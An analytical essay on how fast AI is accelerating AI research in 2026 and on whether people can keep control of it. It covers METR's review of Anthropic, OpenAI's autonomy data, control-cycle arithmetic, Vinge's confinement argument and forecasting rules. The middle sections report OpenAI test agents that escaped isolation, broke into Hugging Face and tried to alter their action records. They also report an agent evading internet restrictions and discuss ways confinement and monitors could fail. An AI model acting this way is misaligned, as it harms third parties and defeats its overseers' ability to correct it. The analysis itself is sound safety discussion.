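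METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Researchers told METR that AI mostly speeds up their work by assisting them. They said AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though they saw "signs of life". METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months. It has limited confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

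METR cautions that the acceleration might apply only to "well-specified tasks", which a computer program or a language model can grade, and not to "messy" ones, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that its best models already get most of the available points, so the newest scores are harder to interpret.

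Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. Bot Mutiny lists what is missing, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Zvi infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in interpreting that evidence, as well as its honesty.

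METR disclosed several facts that help readers decide how far to rely on its findings. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could lose it access in future. None of this suggests that METR exaggerated; if anything, an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient.

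### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's August risk report also stated that AI had greatly sped up the company's research but had not yet doubled its pace, Benzinga reported. METR had read the private version too. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

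According to Zvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, but not a doubling. Six weeks later, METR published its own figure of about two times.

These figures are closer than they look because they measure different things. Anthropic's factor compares its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR's compares recent progress with past progress, whatever caused the difference. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. On that reading, METR's central estimates are consistent with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The calculation ignores the help AI gave before October 2025, and AI's contribution would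 be larger if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas became harder to find.

METR still thinks Anthropic's public wording was misleading. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, uses thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and said Anthropic appears to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration"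 threshold.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day METR published. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

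McCandlish's safety argument for the redactions is reasonable for details of training methods. It is weaker for overall estimates of algorithmic progress, from which competitors could learn how fast Anthropic is moving but not how to copy it. Those estimates would also help outsiders judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

### How much AI does without help

OpenAI has also released data on how often its models finish real research tasks inside the company. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them and recorded whether a person had to step in. Naam reports that on tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. He puts the task length for 80% success at about 15 minutes. That estimate covers the first seven months of 2026, and the result for July alone was much the same. Help Net Security reported in September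 that people had intervened in more than half of the models' successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

With an 86% success rate and nobody there to help, the models would finish only about 22% of projects made up of ten such tasks in a row, if any failure ended the project. With twenty tasks, they would finish about 5%. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because real agents can sometimes notice and repair a failure. But a system that usually succeeds at short tasks may still be far from running a research programme, because the chance of a failure grows with the number of tasks.

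The same success rate can save a great deal of time when a researcher is available to help. She would have to step in on about one task in seven and could spend the rest of her time on something else. OpenAI's data is therefore compatible with METR's finding that research at Anthropic has sped up a lot, mainly through AI assistance.

The lack of improvement by July may mean that better models had not become more independent. But staff tend to hand over harder tasks as models improve, which could keep the success rate level even while ability rises. OpenAI could find out which explanation is right by running the July models on the tasks from January.

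Anthropic's index of its own research gives the opposite impression. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of the work under human supervision. According to Naam, the company's chart shows that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks but completes none entirely by itself. Anthropic notes that its own models made these ratings.

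The rise from 1% to 26% is in Claude's share of the work, which does not measure the speed of research. If an index counts tasks, it can also rise when people add easy new tasks. Suppose people lead 100 tasks a week, and Claude makes small extra analyses so easy that staff ask it for 35 of them. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks, although people lead as many as before. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing how the index changes for a fixed set of important projects.

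### Research questions without known answers

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested more directly whether agents can do research independently. They point out that most existing tests use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. The main alternative is to send AI-written papers to academic reviewers, who are overworked and often inconsistent. They instead use a "shadow evaluation", in which an agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper and its authors grade the agent's answer. Using unpublished papers means the agent cannot find the result online or remember it from training.

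They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either paper's question. The original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result. Salvaggio cited this study as an example of agents persisting with approaches that had clearly failed.

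Two papers are too few to give a failure rate. The graders had also spent months working on their favoured answer and might have undervalued a good answer of another kind. Still, these agents had more time and money than most tests allow, and their engineering succeeded, so a lack of programming skill doesn't explain the failures. Models that can do the engineering but can't choose a promising direction would produce much the same pattern that METR found at Anthropic, with large gains from AI assistance and few important contributions from AI alone.

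The study tested models that were publicly available in mid-2026, and Anthropic's newest internal models are stronger. Researchers could repeat the study with each generation of models, using new unpublished papers. If the papers' authors began to accept the agents' answers, that would be better evidence of autonomous research than a higher benchmark score.

### Why self-reports mislead

Companies often ask their staff how much AI helps, because asking is easier than running a controlled experiment. METR's 2025 trial is the best-known reason to distrust the answers. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

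People still cite the trial to dispute later claims, and *wunan's shortform* on LessWrong uses it this way against figures from an AI developer's system card. But the trial tested early-2025 models with developers who knew their projects extremely well, so it no longer shows that AI slows programmers down. It still shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

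METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points to newer data from a follow-up trial with software developers. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, although both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they might have had to do without it. The experiment therefore missed some of the tasks on which AI helped most. This kind of trial becomes harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

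Surveys avoid that problem, but their results depend on the question. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI made them a median of three times as fast, but raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. Someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast, but most of the extra nine may be of little use. Respondents also estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, during the period of the original trial, in which developers felt faster but were slower. The trial studied different people doing different work, so it doesn't refute the survey estimates, but it is a reason to treat them with caution.

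Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express, those who use its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure of a few months earlier. These figures come from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such evidence in a review of the company's February risk report. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

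Claims like "12 times as productive" are often unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a demanding interpretation of an earlier claim of fourfold productivity, under which the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. An employee who says "four times" may mean only that she finishes the tasks she gives to AI four times as fast.

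Even a true twelvefold gain in productivity could be consistent with METR's estimate. If staff count for a third of research input and progress grows with research input to the power of 0.7, as assumed earlier, staff who are 12 times as productive would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, and staff who are 6 times as productive about 1.5 times as fast. This shows how a company could report dramatic changes in daily work while its models improved at only twice the old pace. It doesn't confirm the polls, because smaller gains combined with a larger role for staff would give the same result.

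### One speed-up or a continuing acceleration

METR's estimate compares two periods, so it can't show by itself whether the pace is still rising. A new training method or the first AI tools good enough to take over most programming could have caused a one-time increase. A loop run entirely by AI would keep accelerating only if the returns to research (r) stayed above 1, and Naam calculates that today's loop is several times too weak to sustain itself.

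Suppose Anthropic now gains 30 points a year on the capability index, twice Epoch AI's recent trend of 15 for the best models. The table shows what would happen if each half-year's gain were 20% smaller than the last, the same size, or 20% larger.

| Half-year | Fading | One-off speed-up | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Second | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Third | 9.6 | 15 | 21.6 |
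| Fourth | 7.7 | 15 | 25.9 |
| Total | 44.3 | 60 | 80.5 |

After one year the totals are 27, 30 and 33 points. METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate equals 22.5 to 42 points a year, so an estimate with that range is too uncertain to distinguish the three cases. In the second year the gains are about 17, 30 and 48 points, and only 30 lies inside the interval. If the benchmarks remain usable, a compounding loop of this strength should be visible within about two years, and a much stronger one would be visible sooner.

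The figure rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when the newest internal models were added to the data, a change well within METR's margin of error. A compounding loop would produce such a rise, but Anthropic might also have made the same gain by finding one good training method in the summer of 2026.

A rising pace would not establish compounding, because a company can also go faster by spending more. Anthropic, for example, could run twice as many copies of Claude on its research and buy the chips for their experiments. To attribute a speedup to better AI, someone would have to hold those resources fixed. Anthropic could give some research teams its newest model and others the model from a year earlier, with equal staff and computing power, and measure how long each team takes to reach the same improvement in training efficiency. If the newer model sped up the work more than the older one did, and its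 successor improved on it by at least as large a factor, the feedback loop would be getting stronger. But staff might refuse to work with the older tools, as METR found with its developers.

Analysts could answer part of the question from existing records, without an experiment. The data METR saw at Anthropic included the history of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, computing in each area of training, and spending on AI agents. An analyst could use them to estimate whether each doubling of efficiency now takes less time than the one before, and how much of the change is due to extra resources. Anthropic removed its estimates of algorithmic progress from the public version of METR's assessment.

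## Whether rapid progress escapes human control

Rapid progress in AI doesn't by itself show that people are about to lose control. Vinge would draw that conclusion if Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, and the pace kept rising. But he would also need premises about how progress compares with people's ability to respond. A car's airbag inflates in less than a tenth of a second, long before the driver can react, yet it is under control because engineers decided years earlier when it should go off.

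### Control as a cycle

To control an AI system, people have to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do, act, and check whether the action worked. If it didn't, they start again. Each stage takes time. If a company's coding agent begins to use passwords nobody gave it, a monitoring program might flag this within minutes, or an engineer might find it in a log a week later. Managers may need a day to decide whether to suspend an agent that customers rely on. Cancelling the passwords takes a few minutes, but checking that the agent hasn't stored others elsewhere could take weeks. Checking is harder if the model can recognise a test and behave well during it.

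Governments are usually slow to act and especially slow to decide. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

If a complete response takes *L* months and some measure of AI capability doubles every *D* months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) before the response is finished. The table applies this formula to METR's time horizon, starting from 16 hours. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, and more recent estimates are around four months.

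| Doubling time | Growth during a 12-month response | Horizon at the end | Growth during a 1-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 53 hours | 1.1-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 128 hours | 1.2-fold |
| 2 months | 64-fold | 1,024 hours | 1.4-fold |

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a regulator who needs a year to respond and starts when models can do two days of a person's work will finish when they can do about three weeks of it. If it doubles every two months, they will be able to do about six months of it by then. The strongest part of the argument from speed is that any fixed response time will eventually be too long if the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

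People would not necessarily lose control even if the time horizon grew 64-fold, because it doesn't measure how much harm a model can cause or how well it can resist control. An operator can cut the power to a data centre as easily when the horizon is 1,000 hours as when it is 16, unless the model has already copied itself elsewhere or persuaded someone to leave the power on. Regulators who know the trend can also write rules for the models they expect in a year, although a sudden jump would upset their plans. They can prepare some responses in advance, as the airbag's designers did. A pause in development would also stop the growth that made a slow response dangerous.

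People can also lose control of software that isn't improving at all, as Knight Capital did with its faulty trading code. What mattered there was how fast the program acted, not how fast anyone was developing a better one. An argument from rapid progress to loss of control therefore needs something like these premises:

1. Without correction, the systems would do serious harm.
2. The harm would become irreversible before people could complete the control cycle.
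3. People could not prepare or automate an adequate response in advance.
4. Development would continue even if people tried to stop it.

Faster progress makes the second and third premises more plausible. It doesn't directly support the first, which depends on what the systems aim at and how people use them, or the fourth, which depends mostly on companies and governments.

### The Hugging Face incident

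In July 2026, people lost control of a group of AI agents for several days. This required neither an intelligence explosion nor any feelings on the agents' part. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to complete in isolation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

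The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Noticing the attack was the slow stage. If AI capability was doubling every four months, it grew by only about 5% in the nine days between the start of the attack and OpenAI's finding. Better detection might therefore have helped, but slower AI progress over those days would not have.

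OpenAI could still intervene afterwards. *Path to Astra* (2026) and a company statement on 18 August describe a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models. OpenAI also withdrew the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (최, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to tell users what it had done, carried on with tasks without permission and accessed outside services without authorization.

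These pauses are evidence against the fourth premise, at least for now, because they show that a company can stop training in its own data centres even when a valuable product is at stake. They don't show that it could stop agents that had established themselves on other people's computers, and the September incident suggests that the first round of fixes was incomplete. The problem also extends beyond these events. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of them with no known harm outside the companies.

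### Vinge's locked house

OpenAI had tried to confine its agents and failed. Vinge thought any such attempt would fail against a superhuman machine. He was answering Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology writer, who argued that people could confine such machines and still examine and use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and supported this with his story of a prisoner whose masters lock him in a house but think a million times more slowly than he does.

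At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. If she needs ten years to plan her escape, she escapes after little more than five minutes of their time, too soon for any committee to notice, decide and act.

The ratio also works against the prisoner. Vinge gives her only limited access to data from outside. If a master takes one minute to read a message and answer it, she waits nearly two years for the reply, so she gets about five replies in ten years. She therefore learns slowly about anything only the masters can tell her, such as which of them is careless. She has to work out the rest from what is already in the house.

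Whether she can escape depends on the lock. If it opens with a secret digital key that she can only guess, trying keys a million times faster barely helps, because the masters can cancel that advantage by making the key 20 binary digits longer (2²⁰ is about a million). But if the software that locks the house has a flaw and she can study the code, years of thought may well reveal it. Real computer systems have many such flaws. Vinge's conclusion is therefore plausible for ordinary software that nobody has proved secure, but he hasn't shown that every form of confinement must fail.

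He also assumes that the masters rely on their own slow attention. They could install a simple program that watches the door at the prisoner's speed and cuts the power if it opens. The factor of a million is also an assumption. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that today's AI works about ten times as fast as a person. At that speed, a ten-year plan would take one year of the masters' time, enough for many inspections. Another assumption in the story is that the prisoner wants to leave.

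Vinge's other argument is about competition and doesn't depend on speed. Developers could build rules into the machine's mind, but he thinks that any rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so people would prefer the dangerous version. A similar argument applies to confinement. An agent that can browse the web, send email and run code is worth more to customers than an isolated one, so companies have a reason to give it that access themselves. But competition doesn't always favour the product with the fewest restrictions. Most customers would rather keep their money in a bank that checks large transfers, even though the checks make it slower.

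Barriers can help even if they only cause delays. Luuk distinguishes an agent's intelligence from its knowledge and its control, meaning the actions its permissions, tools and physical access allow. To cause a catastrophe within days or weeks, a superintelligent agent must have the necessary knowledge or acquire it quickly, turn that knowledge into control quickly, and then misuse that control. If any one of these conditions isn't met, the catastrophe can't happen that fast.

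In one of Luuk's simulations, an agent with excellent judgement finished a digital task about 77 times as fast as one that chose almost at random. When ten of the hundred possible discoveries required slow authorisation, its advantage fell to 18 times, because waiting for approval adds time for both agents and so reduces the ratio between them. For example, if one agent searches for 90 days and another for one day, the second is 90 times as fast. If each also waits ten days for approval, the second is only about nine times as fast.

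However, the simulated agents always wait for approval and never forge it. The result therefore shows how much a barrier slows an agent if the barrier holds, and Vinge doubts that it would. Luuk accepts that his case is weaker in purely digital settings, where tests are quick and an agent can use stolen access instead of getting permission. He therefore recommends systems that "put physics in the loop", so that important actions depend on something that software alone can't speed up.

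### The warning of September 2026

The paper by Chan and colleagues appeared on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They are more cautious than Vinge in their claims. They think AI research "might soon" set off an intelligence explosion through software alone, but say that productivity gains haven't yet reached the necessary threshold and that the evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed. They argue that the possible harm is serious enough to justify preparing now.

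Much of their case is that as people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to discover faults and may lose the expertise to recognise them. The authors estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10¹³ tokens (small pieces of text) per day. On one research benchmark, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten.

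If the lowest figure is right, a company with 4,000 researchers who did nothing but check the machines' work would have about one minute of a person's time for each machine researcher's daily output. The company would have to leave most of the checking to other AI systems, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. A system with harmful aims could also "poison" the development of its successors, so that the fault remained after the system was removed. The workforce estimate assumes that expert AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and it uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, leaving none for customers. But even a workforce a hundred times smaller would be difficult to supervise closely.

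They also calculate how little time there might be to decide. They average estimates from three areas of AI research, which puts the returns to research (*r*) at about 1.4, and assume that AI does all the research without a shortage of computing power or data. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's pace takes five weeks. If a government then took twelve months to pass a law, the law would apply to models ten years more advanced, at today's pace, than those that existed when it started.

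This calculation depends more on its assumptions than the paper's summary of it suggests. It assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast (λ = 1.4), although the paper warns that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.7 and the same *r*, the tenfold acceleration takes about 32 months instead of 17. For two of the three areas, *r* could also plausibly be below 1, in which case progress would fade. The warning doesn't depend on the exact date, but a government could do much more in 32 months than in 17.

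Acting may take longest when it involves the physical world. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and inject them one at a time. In computer security, by contrast, AI might find and repair flaws as fast as it exploits them. The balance between threat and defence could therefore differ greatly between fields, even with the same AI.

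They raise another danger, which is easy to confuse with loss of control over AI. A state or company that got far ahead could use obedient systems to overpower its rivals or escape the courts and legislatures that restrain it. Everyone else would lose control of the operators, and better confinement of the AI would not help because it would already be doing exactly what the operators want.

The authors acknowledge that AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, and that experiments and supply chains might slow its effects on the world. They want governments to prepare before an explosion starts, because afterwards "the window for action may close". Their suggestions include mandatory reports on how much AI research companies have automated, isolated networks for some systems, limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and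 ways to pause particular research workloads. Each would shorten a stage of the control cycle or slow the process that the cycle has to keep up with. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that Pachocki had already said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei (2026) had made that case two weeks before the joint warning, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first, he writes, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers,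 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offers no calculation to support this fear.

Amodei proposes to slow AI progress without halting it. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, so that others could verify the companies' promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law might forbid such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei doesn't want to wait for legislation, which he says "can take time" (*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express).

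Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn from models' failures. Critics of earlier proposals for a pause asked what anyone would do with the extra time, and he agrees that there was no good answer in 2023. Models then couldn't deceive anyone or act independently well enough to be worth studying for those faults, but current models can.

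The formula for delays supports him on this point. If the doubling time rises from four months to eight, growth during a twelve-month response falls from eightfold to 2.8-fold. If it rises from two months to four, growth falls from 64-fold to eightfold. Halving the speed of progress therefore helps most when progress is fastest, if people use the time to improve their response.

A limit on the speed of AI progress also requires a way to measure that speed. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic and still said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 times or 3 times. A regulator with such an imprecise measure could not enforce a limit of, say, twice the old pace. It would be easier to regulate things an inspector can observe, such as whether a person has to approve each large training run.

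*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced AI. Amodei still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If that is wrong, better monitoring of a slightly slower race won't be enough. Zvi also points out that a company that tries to lead on safety by building the best models encourages others to build faster too.

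Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, thinks slowing AI progress would be useless against a real intelligence explosion. He argues that if an explosion can begin once AI reaches some threshold, halving the speed of progress would only delay it, say from 2032 to 2037, and the alignment research done in the meantime would immediately become outdated. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he doesn't believe people could arrange one.

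This objection assumes that an explosion starts by itself when a model becomes capable enough. In practice, someone has to give the model chips, let it launch training runs and put its successors to work. A rule that keeps people in charge of those steps could slow the loop after the threshold as well as before it. Smith can reply, as Vinge does in his argument about competition, that a company or country that ignored the rule would win the race. That would be a reason to doubt that people would enforce limits on one another, but it wouldn't show that enforced limits have no effect.

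### Slow adoption and many competitors

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on a 2025 paper with his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the products made with it and from the spread of those products. A large language model is an invention, for example, and a code editor that uses one is a product. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a company that releases a better model in the spring and builds a legal research tool on it by the summer, but still has to persuade law firms to use the tool. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan expects that even if advanced AI eventually transforms society, it will do so slowly.

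Slow adoption gives people time to notice and correct faults. If ten hospitals try a diagnostic system and it misses a type of cancer, other hospitals can learn from the mistake before they buy the system. People can also still refuse to adopt a system.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI without stopping its development. Engineers already limit the damage from powerful or unreliable machinery by giving each component only the access it needs, monitoring it, and using circuit breakers to cut it off when something goes wrong. These methods don't require proof that the machine has good aims. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a rebuttal of their paper, reports that Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work and regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

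Their argument works best for AI adopted by hospitals, law firms and other cautious institutions. It works less well for research inside AI companies, where researchers use the latest models before anyone else can buy them. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic the AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits to more than 80% in about 16 months, so adoption can be very quick when a company uses its own models. Slow adoption also doesn't protect outsiders, since OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems even though Hugging Face hadn't adopted them. The engineering methods are still worth using in both cases, but somebody has to apply them properly before the agents start work.

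The economist Robin Hanson accepts that growth could become extremely fast but doubts that a single AI project would far outpace all others. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he suggested that the world economy might eventually double every week to month. In a debate with Yudkowsky the same year, he argued that progress usually consists of many small innovations, which rivals copy or buy from one another. If that holds for AI, no single system outgrows the rest of the world, and many companies and governments can still check each other.

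The strength of this argument depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that models with public weights are about four months behind the best private ones. If time horizons double every four months, the best private models have a time horizon twice as long as that of the public models. If time horizons double every month and the delay stays the same, the best private models' time horizon is 16 times as long. Faster progress would therefore widen the lead unless AI also sped up copying.

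Hanson's scenario also makes a single winner less likely, but it does less to prevent a general loss of human control. A thousand competing AI systems might keep one another in check while people understood less and less of what any of them did. With many developers, progress would also continue if one company paused. The pauses at OpenAI worked as they did because the company controlled the chips its models ran on.

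### Losing control without an explosion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose their influence even if AI improved steadily and no system rebelled. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more of this work, these institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

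Suppose a state comes to collect most of its revenue from a few AI companies. Its finances then depend less on its citizens' earnings, and so less on educating them and keeping them content. The companies gain influence over its laws, perhaps using AI to write their arguments. Citizens can still vote, but the information they use and the officials who carry out their decisions increasingly rely on these AI systems. Each change may be legal and profitable, and none requires an AI to disobey anyone.

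In such a case the control cycle fails for reasons that have little to do with speed. Nobody raises an alarm, because no single event is an emergency. People who benefit from each step oppose reversing it, and after some years the institutions may not work without the AI. Even a decade of warning would help little if people had already lost the power to act on it.

The weak point is the claim that institutions stay responsive to people because they depend on them economically. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have considerable political influence in most democracies because they vote. While people still have the vote, they could use it to tax AI companies and reserve certain decisions for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that pensioners live in states that still need the labour and consent of everyone else. No country has yet had a state that needs neither, so the scenario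 shows that a slow loss of control is possible, but we can't use it to estimate reliably how likely that is.

Smith reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. In November 2026, he wrote in Noahpinion that steady progress may be as dangerous as an explosion, and perhaps hard to distinguish from one. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, yet people don't call that an intelligence explosion. At the current rate, he expects it to surpass people in most fields soon. He also notes that technologies such as electricity tended to have little effect on an industry until they became worth adopting, and then to change it quickly. This complicates the argument that adoption will be slow, because a slowly rising average can hide abrupt changes in particular industries.

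The same can happen with dangerous abilities. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Someone who tested only single steps would see success rise by nine percentage points, from 90% to 99%, while the chance of a successful attack rose almost sevenfold.

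Smith is less convincing if he means that rapid and steady progress are equally dangerous. If an advance that would take ten years at a steady pace happens in one, people who need a year to respond get one chance to correct their mistakes instead of ten. But those ten chances help only if people notice the mistakes and are willing to act. Paul Christiano, who long expected AI to take off gradually, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

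## What the critiques change in forecasts

In late 2026, forecasters with much the same public evidence gave dates for superhuman AI ranging from 2027 to the second half of the century. They disagreed about some facts, but they also used the same words for different events. The objections to the intelligence-explosion argument suggest several rules that would make forecasts easier to compare and check.

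### Rules for forecasting

A forecaster should predict something that people can observe, which rules out "waking up" and "the start of self-improvement". According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the automation of AI research is unlikely to "happen" as one recognisable event, and most of it will take place behind closed doors. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by what a company would choose. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) predict an Automated Coder, which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition avoids questions about awareness, but no company is likely to face that choice, so somebody still has to judge what it would prefer.

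Forecasters should also name the scale they use. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares his own and others' forecasts with what happened. He admits that he had not fully appreciated what steady progress on a logarithmic scale implies: a benchmark score rising from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one rising from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

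A threshold on the scale also needs a justification. Daniel Kokotajlo used to think that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate. In April 2026 he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his assumed doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brought his forecast date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

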